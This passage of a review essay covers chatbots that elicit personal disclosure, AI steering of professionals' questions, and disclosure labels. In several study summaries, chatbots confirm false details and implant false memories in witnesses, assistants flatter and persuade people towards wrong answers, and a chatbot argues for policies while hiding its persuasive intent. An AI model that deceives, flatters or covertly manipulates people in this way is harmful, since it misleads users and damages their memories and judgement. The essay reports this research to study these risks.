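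The researchers also compare response rates, but they measure them differently for the chatbots and the form. On average, two of the chatbot groups answered 84% and 88% of the personal questions they received. For the form, the researchers report that 6% of people filled in every field. Someone who filled in all but one field would have a high response rate by the first measure but would not be counted in the 6%.

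People wrote little in the form. Of the three who used the box for other information, one mentioned country music, another travel, and the third family and reading. By contrast, a chatbot user who asked for honeymoon advice described meeting her fiancé at 16 and said her mother still opposed the match. A form can't include a follow-up question about how a couple met after someone mentions a honeymoon.

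This result is consistent with the 2018 drinking experiment, in which students reported about as many drinks in an online survey as to a chatbot. Those students were all asked the same questions as part of a study, whereas the people here could decline the entire form. A chatbot may therefore be better than a form at getting people to answer, but no better at getting truthful answers. Four of the 12 people who gave details on the form gave false ones, including all three who completed every field.

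### Chatbots that remember

Many companies are adding chatbot features that could increase disclosure, though most don't build chatbots to steal data. One such feature is personalisation, in which a chatbot adapts its replies to what it knows about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether personalisation leads people to reveal more. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

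The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the chatbot. One started afresh each day, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey that everyone completed beforehand. People rated both personalised versions as clearly more personal than the version that started afresh.

Participants' reports of how much they disclosed did not differ significantly between the versions. Each day, they rated how intimate or deep the conversation had been, and at the end they rated how much they had discussed topics such as their deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about.

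The transcripts hint that people revealed more to the version with memory. The researchers had a language model count statements in which people revealed feelings, opinions, personal experiences or facts about themselves. The average count was 3.34 with the memory version and 3.04 with the version that started afresh, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The count also rose faster with memory (p = 0.011), but this analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

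The published estimates imply that the gap grew from about 0.1 on the first day to about 0.5 on the fifth. This is what we would expect if memory mattered, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But the extra statements were mostly opinions and personal experiences, and "I think she did it to spite me" counts the same as a painful confession. People may have shared more without noticing, or they may have said more things that weren't intimate.

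Akbulut and colleagues also asked people at the end whether they regretted sharing information about themselves. Regret was slightly higher with both personalised versions than with the version that started afresh, but neither difference was significant. A figure caption in the paper reads that the survey-based version "may increase" regret, which is more than the test supports. The estimated increase was 0.14 points on what appears to be a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from a decrease of 0.04 to an increase of 0.32, so a large effect is unlikely.

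However, people answered the question before the researchers explained how each version had used their information, and they might have felt differently afterwards. For example, a patient may not regret telling a chatbot about her drinking until she finds out who else can read it.

Time had clearer effects than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated their conversations as more intimate and revealed more, as measured by the model. By the end, they also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. The study had no group without a chatbot, and the assigned topics changed from day to day, so getting used to the chatbot may not be the only reason for these changes. Still, people seem to grow more open with a chatbot even when it has no memory.

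### What people tell ChatGPT

Experiments like these assign people a chatbot and often a topic. To see what people disclose without such assignments, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 users in the United States and Europe to request and donate their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The analysis covers about 756,000 turns, each a message and its reply, from January 2023 to October 2025. Most of these users probably didn't know when they were typing that researchers would read their messages.

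The researchers used GPT-4o to label each turn by whether the user revealed personal data and whether ChatGPT acted as an assistant that followed instructions, an advisor that offered expertise, or a companion. Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18% to 20% of assistant or advisor turns. They also did so more often when ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, for example by expressing sympathy (26% of turns, compared with 20%).

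Disclosure also became more common over time. In the early months, 60% to 70% of users revealed something personal. After GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share rose steadily to more than 90%, and users revealed a wider range of information.

A more human-like ChatGPT may have led people to reveal more, but several other explanations also fit the data.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the topic. Mental health accounted for 24.3% of companion conversations, and people reveal personal data in more than half of conversations about it, so companion turns would contain a lot of personal data even if ChatGPT's manner had no effect. Role play accounted for another 43.3%, and some of the personal data there may belong to invented characters. Drafting emails and looking for jobs have little to do with companionship, but they also involved personal data in more than half of conversations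 because people need to give names and work histories for those tasks.

Disclosure could also cause the human-like behaviour, rather than the reverse. If someone writes that their father has died, ChatGPT will probably say that it is sorry, and the researchers count such sympathy as human-like behaviour. The companion label has a similar problem, because a model used to identify social or emotional exchanges may treat a confession as a sign of one.

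The cause of the rise over time is unclear because several things changed at once. GPT-4o brought new voice features, people began using ChatGPT for more subjects, and its replies became more human-like. The measure also depends on how much people use the system, because it counts anyone who reveals something at least once. If a user discloses something in 5% of conversations and never becomes more open, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, over 20 conversations, and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, over 50. Heavier use alone could therefore produce a rise like the one in the data.

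GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect. Compared with human judgements of 50 sampled conversations, they were 79% accurate on personal data and 72% accurate on ChatGPT's role. Karnam and colleagues only included people who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity and were willing to share their histories, so guarded users are probably rare in the sample. Nobody checked whether the disclosures were true, so fake details were counted too.

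Comparing the same person's conversations about the same topic before and after a change in ChatGPT would remove some of these problems. But the person's life might also have changed in that time, or they might have grown used to the system. Only OpenAI could randomly give some users a more human-like version and compare what they reveal with what other users reveal.

Even that comparison would need to separate the effect of seeming human from the effect of being useful. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but they described telling it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have because it understood their situation in depth and helped them with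 it.

The study can't show how common this is, because its 21 participants were chosen for having felt empathy from a chatbot. But their accounts fit the complaints about the direct and help-first bots, whose users objected most to questions unrelated to the help they wanted. If people disclose in large part because a chatbot is useful, a developer could remove its name, face and expressions of sympathy and still collect nearly as much personal information.

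## Can an AI system steer the questions that professionals ask?

The clinic's patient still has to see her doctor, who will also ask her questions. Question steering is an AI system's influence on which questions a person asks, in what order and in what words. It matters most for professionals who question people or systems as part of their job, such as clinicians, investigators, auditors and researchers. Steering can be unintentional, and it can improve or distort an inquiry.

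Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she sleeps badly. An assistant on the doctor's screen might suggest asking about caffeine. The clinic's chatbot might already have interviewed her, so the doctor starts from its record of that interview. Or the doctor might ask a language model what commonly causes poor sleep, read that stress does, and ask the patient about her job. In each case an AI system has affected the doctor's next question, but a researcher would need a different experiment to prove each effect.

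| What the AI system does | What would demonstrate steering |
|---|---|
| Suggests questions to the professional | Professionals who get different suggestions ask about different topics |
| Interviews the person itself | Professionals who get records of different AI interviews ask different questions afterwards |
| Answers the professional's questions | Professionals who get different answers ask different questions next |

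Most of the evidence does not meet these tests. Researchers have usually measured how interviewers felt about suggestions, what witnesses remembered, or whether people adopted an assistant's answer. Any effect on a professional's next question has to be inferred from those results.

### Twenty topics and time for eight

An assistant can steer an inquiry without saying anything false. Suppose 20 topics, including alcohol, could be relevant to a patient's poor sleep, and the appointment has time for eight. If the doctor picks topics at random, the chance of reaching alcohol is 40%.

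Now suppose an assistant fills five of the eight places with sensible topics, such as caffeine and noise, but never offers alcohol. The doctor picks the other three from the 15 topics that remain, so the chance falls to 3 in 15, or 20%. In general, if there are *N* topics, the doctor has time for *k* of them, and the assistant fills *a* of those places, the chance of reaching a topic the assistant never offers is (*k* − *a*) / (*N* − *a*).

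| Situation | Chance that the doctor asks about alcohol |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 8/20 = 40% |
| Assistant fills two of the eight places | 6/18 = 33% |
| Assistant fills five of the eight places | 3/15 = 20% |
| Assistant fills seven of the eight places | 1/13 = 8% |
| Assistant adds five topics and the visit runs long enough to cover them as well | 8/15 = 53% |

The last row shows that suggestions do harm only if they displace the doctor's own questions. If they are added to the usual eight, they cover five topics, so the doctor's own questions are more likely to include alcohol. If the assistant suggests alcohol and the doctor accepts, the chance that the doctor asks about it is 100%.

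Real doctors don't pick topics at random. A doctor who always asks about alcohol will do so regardless of what the assistant suggests, while one who asks only if there is time at the end may never ask. The calculation therefore describes professionals who have no firm plan.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, makes the general point that a system can influence how people interpret a subject by changing which facts and examples it is most likely to mention, without inventing any. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Someone always has to decide what an assistant puts first. The AI system in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) helps patients rather than doctors. Its instructions are to pick the three most important questions or topics to raise, and to encourage patients to ask about alternatives to the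 proposed treatment or tests. Both instructions are reasonable, and both affect what patient and doctor spend their time on.

### Follow-up questions from a hidden assistant

In *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 interviewers live suggestions from GPT-4o. Each interviewer brought a topic and an outline, then spent 15 to 30 minutes on a video call interviewing a researcher who played the interviewee. A second researcher joined as a co-interviewer, typed the answers into GPT-4o and asked some of the follow-up questions it produced. The interviewers learned only afterwards that a language model had written those questions.

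A companion paper, *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), reports the interviewers' ethical concerns. Both papers describe ten women and seven men aged 21 to 35, with the same mix of experience and the same set-up, and both include some of the same remarks. They evidently draw on the same sessions, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Most interviewers found the questions useful. One said that a follow-up caught "exactly the point I had missed". Others liked having time to think while the interviewee answered someone else, or felt bolder with support. One said that a question offered another direction when they were unsure where to go next, and that this led to some good answers.

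The same questions also disrupted interviewers' plans. One wanted to find out what smart homes lacked, but a question from the co-interviewer moved the conversation towards emotional value. Another had planned to approach the main question gradually, but the co-interviewer asked it early, which left little to talk about. A third usually couldn't get back on track: "My own pace was cut and I had to skip my next question." These are examples of the displacement in the calculation, where someone else's question replaces the interviewer's own.

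These accounts are the closest thing here to direct evidence that suggestions steer professionals, but they don't measure how much. Zhang and colleagues had no interviews without suggestions for comparison and did not count the topics covered. The interviewers also thought the questions came from a colleague, who asked them aloud. A suggestion on a screen would be much easier to ignore. Ten of the 17 were novices, who may have been more willing to follow the suggestions.

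When the interviewers learned where the questions came from, most wanted a person to keep the final say. They suggested that an assistant signal when it has a question, for example by turning on a light or "raising its hand", and wait for permission. One thought a machine would be easier to overrule than a human colleague who insists on a point. The researchers distinguish "backstage" use, in which the system passes questions to a person who decides whether to ask them, from "frontstage" use, in which it speaks to the interviewee directly. They recommend backstage use by default for experienced interviewers, who mainly valued suggestions that were surprising but still advanced their own line of questioning.

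The ethical concerns included offensive wording, unequal treatment of people who are unused to technology, and uncertainty about who is responsible when a suggested question causes harm. Two other concerns suggest that the tool could make interviewees more guarded. An interviewer who keeps glancing at suggestions may seem not to be listening, and people with very private experiences may trust the interviewer less if an AI system is processing what they say. A researcher played every interviewee, so the sessions could not test whether this happens.

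A prototype for search-and-rescue teams suggests follow-up questions while an interviewer talks to a missing person's friends and family. In an even smaller trial, two interviewers used it in three mock interviews, and some suggestions opened lines of inquiry they had not considered. This kind of steering is welcome, but nobody measured whether it would have produced more clues.

### Good questions and good interviews

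Software analysts hold requirements interviews to find out what future users need from a system. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, used transcripts of 14 such interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. They had GPT-4o write a follow-up question at 20 points where the interviewer had asked one. One group of people rated the model's questions, and another rated the interviewers'. Both groups rated how relevant and clear each question was and how informative an answer it would encourage.

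The model's questions did no worse on any of the three. In a further experiment, GPT-4o and human analysts both had to avoid a specified interviewing mistake, and the model's questions scored higher. These results are good evidence that an analyst could use the model's questions. But the raters judged each question by itself, and steering happens over a whole interview. For example, eight clear, relevant questions about apartment prices would each score well, but the analyst would learn nothing about location.

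Specialists in interviewing children recommend open invitations such as "Tell me what happened", which let the child decide what to mention. They advise limiting option-posing questions, which ask for a yes or no or offer a choice, because children may guess. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on writing one follow-up to each of 100 interview excerpts and on conducting complete ten-minute interviews with simulated children.

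| Task and measure | GPT-4 | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Single follow-ups: open invitations | 67.8% | 5.4% |
| Single follow-ups: option-posing questions | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| Whole interviews: recommended questions, average number | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Whole interviews: other questions, average number | 17.7 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 easily beat psychologists at writing single questions, but in whole interviews only about a third of its questions were of a recommended type, compared with nearly three quarters of the professionals'. The two comparisons involved different people, and 21 of the 32 professionals in the whole interviews had received feedback on their technique. Software classified GPT-4's live questions while people classified the professionals', and the two methods agreed only moderately. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because it is so wide. GPT-4 is far behind the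 models of 2026, so these numbers matter less than the possibility that ratings of single questions don't predict how a model conducts an interview.

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of an adult and a child playing. An older model, GPT-3.5, then wrote all the questions for 40 of the children, and a researcher read them out. Untrained university students questioned the other 38.

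The model was instructed to always try to use open questions. The researchers classed one of its 435 questions as open and 274 (63%) as closed. Another 126 were directive questions, such as "What did they photograph?", which the researchers also count as recommended. The students had the same instructions and did about as badly, with 58% of their questions closed.

The children gave fewer false details in answer to the model's questions, but the model asked fewer than half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. Both kinds of interview produced about the same number of distinct correct details, so the model got similar information more efficiently. The researcher who read its questions aloud had no control over them. Few professionals would follow an assistant so strictly, but those who are tired or short of time may come close.

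### How a question can plant a memory

An AI system that conducts the interview can also change what the other person remembers. The main risk comes from leading questions, which contain information the person hasn't mentioned or imply which answer the questioner wants. "He hit you, didn't he?" does both. Other leading questions are harder to spot, such as the clinic's chatbot asking "How many glasses of wine do you have with dinner?" This question implies that the patient drinks wine, and does so at meals, so she can answer truthfully and leave out the spirits she drinks at night.

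*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested leading questions on 200 adults. One of the researchers was Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments since the 1970s have shown that the wording of a question can change what eyewitnesses report. Everyone watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery and then played Pac-Man for about as long.

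The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. One group answered no questions at this stage. The other three answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, one in an online survey, one from a scripted "AI police chatbot", and one from a version of that chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. Five of the questions were misleading, including whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but answering either yes or no meant accepting that there was a car.

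The GPT-4 version had instructions to confirm answers that agreed with the false details. When one witness said there was a camera, the chatbot told them they were correct, repeated the detail about the car and added that the footage could be key evidence. Another witness correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. The witness later reported seeing one.

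After another short break, everyone answered a questionnaire about the video, and did so again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that people in each group reported remembering.

| Questioning after the video | False details remembered the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
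| GPT-4 chatbot that confirmed false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of details, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. With the GPT-4 chatbot, the average witness accepted 1.8 of the five details, more than three times the figure for people who had not been questioned. A week later, the chatbot group's figure was only 1.8 times as high as the unquestioned group's, because the unquestioned group's false memories had nearly doubled. The first questionnaire may have caused some of that increase, since it included questions about tattoos and other things those people hadn't seen.

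The comparison between the two chatbots best isolates the effect of the language model. Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the model's comments account for the extra 9.6 percentage points. This difference was just significant in the researchers' own test (p = 0.04), and the published standard deviations imply a plausible range of roughly 0 to 19 points. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the survey's, so putting leading questions in a chat window made no clear difference by itself.

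The experiment shows that false confirmation strengthens false memories. A scripted chatbot or a police officer who gave the same confirmations might have done as much damage, but Chan and colleagues tested neither. An ordinary chatbot might confirm a witness's honest mistake, even though an investigator is unlikely to instruct it to endorse falsehoods. The research on sycophancy found that language models often accept a user's framing without such an instruction.

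*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work with 180 participants and found that subtle misinformation in a chatbot's conversation also increased false memories. The two research teams overlapped heavily and the method changed, so the study is not an independent replication.

Neither experiment included an investigator who read the transcripts. An investigator who saw a tattoo mentioned could ask the next witness to describe it, which would turn one chatbot's error into another leading question. This kind of question steering is an inference from what happened to the witnesses.

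### Interviews that leave the facts alone

A chatbot can also help witnesses if it asks neutral questions. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 adults acted as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered a short series of set questions from a person, a third answered similar questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and a third answered none. A week later, everyone had a full interview in person.

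| Early questioning | Correct details a week later | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| Person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

People who had talked to ChatCharlie recalled about 50% more correct details than those with no early interview. This is probably because recalling an event soon afterwards strengthens the memory, which would explain why a human interviewer helped about as much. The experiment suggests that false memories depend on whether the questions add information about the event or only ask for it, rather than on whether a chatbot asks them.

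Even neutral questions determine what goes into the record. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built a GPT-4o chatbot to conduct requirements interviews and tested it in 33 simulated interviews. It made about as many interviewing mistakes as people do and collected at most 73.7% of the requirements. A transcript doesn't show which requirements were missed because nobody asked about them.

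The researchers propose using such interviews to give human analysts a first picture of a project and so focus the analysts' own interviews, which would deliberately steer what they ask. This works well if the analysts look for the missing quarter, but badly if they use their time to refine the part they already have. The experiment stopped before that stage, so we don't know which they would do.

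Doctors could face the same problem with medical histories taken by chatbots. Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, point out that most evaluations of these chatbots have examined diagnostic accuracy or user satisfaction rather than whether the history is complete. Some systems also organise the answers. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes Anthropic Interviewer, which conducts large-scale interviews and converts open-ended answers into a more structured form. A professional who sees only the structured version depends on the system's choice of questions and categories, and the patient may also have shaded their answers.

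### When the professional questions the AI

A professional who consults a language model may base the next question on its answer. If the answer gives stress as the likely cause of a patient's poor sleep, the doctor may ask about work, family and money, and get plausible answers to all three. None of the experiments discussed here gave professionals different AI answers and recorded what they asked next, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from research on whether people trust a wrong answer and whether models settle on an answer too soon.

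In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on the model.

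| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by the always-right assistant | Persuaded by the always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see it | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad assistant. Without that feedback, it persuaded people about half the time, and the researchers regard the two assistants as equally persuasive. Conversations with a model persuaded people more than a hint alone did. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked with success.

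These results apply to professional questioning only by analogy. The first experiment used 123 students, who had no special knowledge of the questions and chose between two answers. A doctor asking about poor sleep knows far more about the subject and can ask as many questions as time allows. But professionals often lack the feedback that protected the students. An auditor who accepts an assistant's explanation of an odd payment may never find out that it was wrong.

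Models can also commit to an explanation too early. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) studies this in technical troubleshooting, using cases from 303 online forum threads. In the paper's running example, a water pump sometimes fails to start. A model might attribute this to the pressure switch when the real fault is a worn capacitor, the part that helps start the motor.

Their system tries to avoid this by keeping several explanations open and asking questions that separate them. Each explanation has a weight. After each answer, the system multiplies the weight by a factor for how well the explanation fits, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

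new weight = (old weight × fit) / (sum of old weight × fit for all explanations)

Suppose a dead switch starts with a weight of 0.6 and a worn capacitor with 0.4. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers stress that the weights are rough guides rather than true probabilities.) The system asks whether the motor hums when it fails to start. The answer is yes, which fits a worn capacitor well (0.8) and a dead switch badly (0.2). The switch's weight falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27, and the capacitor's rises to 0.73. If the system had instead asked how old the pump is, and the answer had fitted both explanations equally, the weights would not have changed.

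A mechanic whose assistant has already diagnosed a faulty switch has little reason to ask about humming. Questions about the switch's age and wiring may all get answers that seem to fit the diagnosis, so asking more of them doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Marozzo and Liò likewise say that further interaction does not always keep a model from making a premature diagnosis. But their tests used a simulated user, so they provide evidence only about the model's reasoning, not a mechanic's.

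Professionals can also steer AI systems. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), what clinicians tell a model can push it towards good or bad recommendations. If a doctor mentions suspecting stress, the model may agree, and the doctor may then treat that agreement as a second opinion. The doctor and the model would then have influenced each other, and it would be hard to tell from the transcript which did so first.

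In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, family physicians worked through two patient scenarios, one about chest pain and one about breathlessness, and saw a list of possible diagnoses for only one of them. The researchers varied which scenario came with the list. Researchers could adapt this design to test directly whether an AI system steers physicians' questions. They would replace the list with a language model's answer, vary which cause it named first, and record every question the physicians then asked.

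### Wider inquiries and expert users

The case against worrying about steering is that habit, fatigue and first guesses already steer people, so an assistant that interrupts a bad habit helps them. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial with simulated patients and found that general practitioners diagnosed more accurately when they saw a list of possible diagnoses early on. The lists did not come from a language model. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning behind such systems, which is that the first explanations a doctor thinks of strongly affect whether the diagnosis is right.

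If early ideas matter so much, a list that omits the right diagnosis could do harm, just as one that includes it will help. A list of about 20 possibilities, like those for the two scenarios above, is less likely to omit the right diagnosis than a chatbot's reply that discusses one or two.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians in real clinics with and without AI Consult, a tool that gives feedback during visits. Those with the tool spent longer on visits, especially when it flagged more concerns, and wrote longer notes. They also made fewer treatment errors than the other group in visits of the same length, so the extra time doesn't fully explain the improvement.

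This fits the last row of the topic calculation, in which suggestions add to an inquiry because the visit runs longer. A clinic that used the same tool but kept every appointment at ten minutes might see more displacement. The study did not count the clinicians' questions, and longer notes could mean that clinicians documented the same conversation more fully. All 36 clinicians in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool improved care, but more than a third of the group didn't respond.

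Experts should be harder to steer, because they have a plan and can recognise a poor suggestion. Some of the 17 interviewers fit this pattern. A novice thought the hidden assistant's questions were at doctoral level. One of the two most experienced interviewers noticed that a question had moved a detailed discussion back to generalities, and concluded that the co-interviewer might not know the field. These are only two people, and their topics differed, but the contrast is what we would expect if expertise helps.

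Experts can be misled too, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions, saw a model's answer and sources for each, and could then change their own answers. The model made them more accurate overall, but some relied on it when it was wrong, even though they had to judge whether each source supported its answer. Like the students who discussed physics without feedback, they never learned whether the model was right.

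Those physicians had an answer to check. Expertise gives less protection against omission, because the doctor can't see a question that the system never suggested. An experienced doctor may notice a wrong suggestion about the patient's sleep, and a wrong diagnosis may come to light when the treatment fails. But if five sensible suggestions use up the appointment and nobody mentions alcohol, the conversation still seems productive to the doctor, who has a full page of notes.

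## What reduces the risks, and what does it cost?

A clinic that wants honest answers has to decide how human its chatbot should seem. Researchers disagree about this partly because they worry about different dangers. A friendly chatbot might lead a lonely patient to reveal things she later regrets, or make a heavy drinker feel judged and understate her drinking.

### Is human-likeness the problem?

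The usual advice to users is to remember that a chatbot is only a program and that they are imagining its personality. Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that such advice will increasingly fail. They agree that LLMs have no true empathy or social understanding. But the models write empathetically, infer users' traits from text and imitate human conversation, often better than people do. Users are therefore responding to what the system really does, which a warning doesn't change.

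This is an argument, not a test of warnings. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, because their video presenting LLMs as machines made little difference to how much mind people attributed to them. But participants may already have thought LLMs had little mind, leaving little to correct.

In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), an article for general readers, Peter, West and Riemer support a legal duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but they don't expect it to be enough. They also want a test of human-likeness. Companies would have to publish a rating, and lawmakers could set limits for particular settings and age groups. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) compares these ratings to those on films and games. Ibrahim and colleagues' AnthroBench, which counts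 human-like behaviours, could be a starting point. But a rating would help the clinic only if it predicted what patients reveal or hide, which Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure.

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how human-like design might cause harm, focusing on trust and emotional attachment. The researchers accept trust that matches what a system can do, but worry about trust that comes from feeling close to it. People may then tell it things they would normally tell only a friend, partner or relative, and may be unable to get the information back. Attachment could also give the system's developers influence over what users believe and do.

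The same paper cites research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare can make people ashamed and reluctant to share critical information. Human-like design could therefore lead the same woman to tell a companion app too much and her clinic too little. The paper identifies possible harms but doesn't estimate how common they are. It describes the effects of human-like AI as often benign and its longer-term social risks as hypothetical.

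Other critics object to the relationship itself. *Tool or Companion?*, an article on preventing psychological harm, describes an exchange in which the user discloses and the system responds without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability. The American campaign group Public Citizen says human-like design can deceive even people who know they are talking to a machine.

The case for warmth is strongest where someone might otherwise not speak at all. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), both users and non-users who saw companion chatbots as more conscious and human-like also reported greater benefits for their social health. This is a correlation, and people who benefit from a chatbot may come to see it as more human. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, notes that human-like design may help people feel connected and reports that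 researchers want its use to depend on the context.

That seems right, because different services need different things. A chatbot for people in distress may do well to keep them talking, even if their account is incomplete. A clinic screening for alcohol problems needs to know accurately how much patients drink, and although the humanised survey bot got adolescents to disclose more, they also gave answers that made them look better.

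### A plain form, and when to show it

The clinic could change the format by topic, using a friendly chatbot for questions about sleep and work and a plain form for questions about alcohol. Research on computer questionnaires supports using a form instead of a human interviewer for embarrassing subjects. The evidence for using a form instead of a skilled chatbot is much weaker, since it depends largely on the 2018 drinking experiment.

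That experiment also suggests the form might come too late, because the relevant and generic bots differed only in their small talk. A patient who has just had a pleasant chat may still feel observed while filling in the form. The clinic could avoid this by putting the form first, but Cox and colleagues' participants seemed more comfortable with a companion's emotional questions after a day of easy ones. Neither experiment compared a form before the chat with one after it, but a clinic could easily test this.

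Forms have drawbacks too. Most people skipped the optional form that Zhan and colleagues offered. Making the alcohol question compulsory would prevent missing answers, but some people might give false ones instead. A form also can't detect that "ten drinks" all came on Saturday and follow up.

Giving a chatbot a plain manner from the start is easier than imposing one later. When the developers of Replika, a companion app, added safety measures that made its chatbots colder, some users said they were "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe this case in their 2024 paper, suggest involving users in such changes. A clinic's intake bot is unlikely to inspire that much attachment, but one that talks to patients every day for months might.

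### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The least intrusive remedy is a label telling people they are talking to an AI. The label had small and inconsistent effects on how people talked about themselves in the experiments that varied only the label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a label protects people from persuasion, and whether they also need to know what the chatbot is trying to do.

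In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their support again. The researchers told the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Participants had to complete two rounds of messages and could continue to six.

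The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, and the chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to. The first group saw no disclosure. The second saw a card that identified the chatbot as an AI. The card was shown for at least ten seconds, followed by a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. The third group's card also included the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions (including the one to hide its goal), and the kinds of evidence it would use. Their banner also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

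Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when the chatbot's intent was also disclosed.

The evidence that the label failed is unusually strong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After statistical adjustment, the two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the 90% interval (−1.97 to 2.08) was well inside that margin. The label also did not make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it.

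Disclosing the intent changed nearly everything else the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Effect of adding intent to the AI label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support (0 to 100) | −6.83 | −9.26 to −4.40 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | −5.02 | −7.78 to −2.26 |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt (1 to 7) | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Feeling that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1 to 7) | +0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
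| Arguing back mentally (1 to 7) | +0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| Support for penalties against the campaign (1 to 7) | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.51 |

Anger stayed low in all three groups. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on how much people already supported the policy. People who knew the chatbot's intent wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

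The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. A label might matter more where people could mistake a chatbot for a person, such as on the phone.

The experiment used only one model and one style of persuasion, and the researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They can't tell which part of the longer disclosure mattered. They also can't tell how many people would walk away from a chatbot that announced its purpose, because participants had to complete two rounds. The effect might fade once people had seen many such announcements.

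Voluntary disclosure also penalises honesty, because a campaign that admits its intent persuades people less and attracts criticism. Concealing that intent avoids both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since otherwise a campaign could misstate its purpose.

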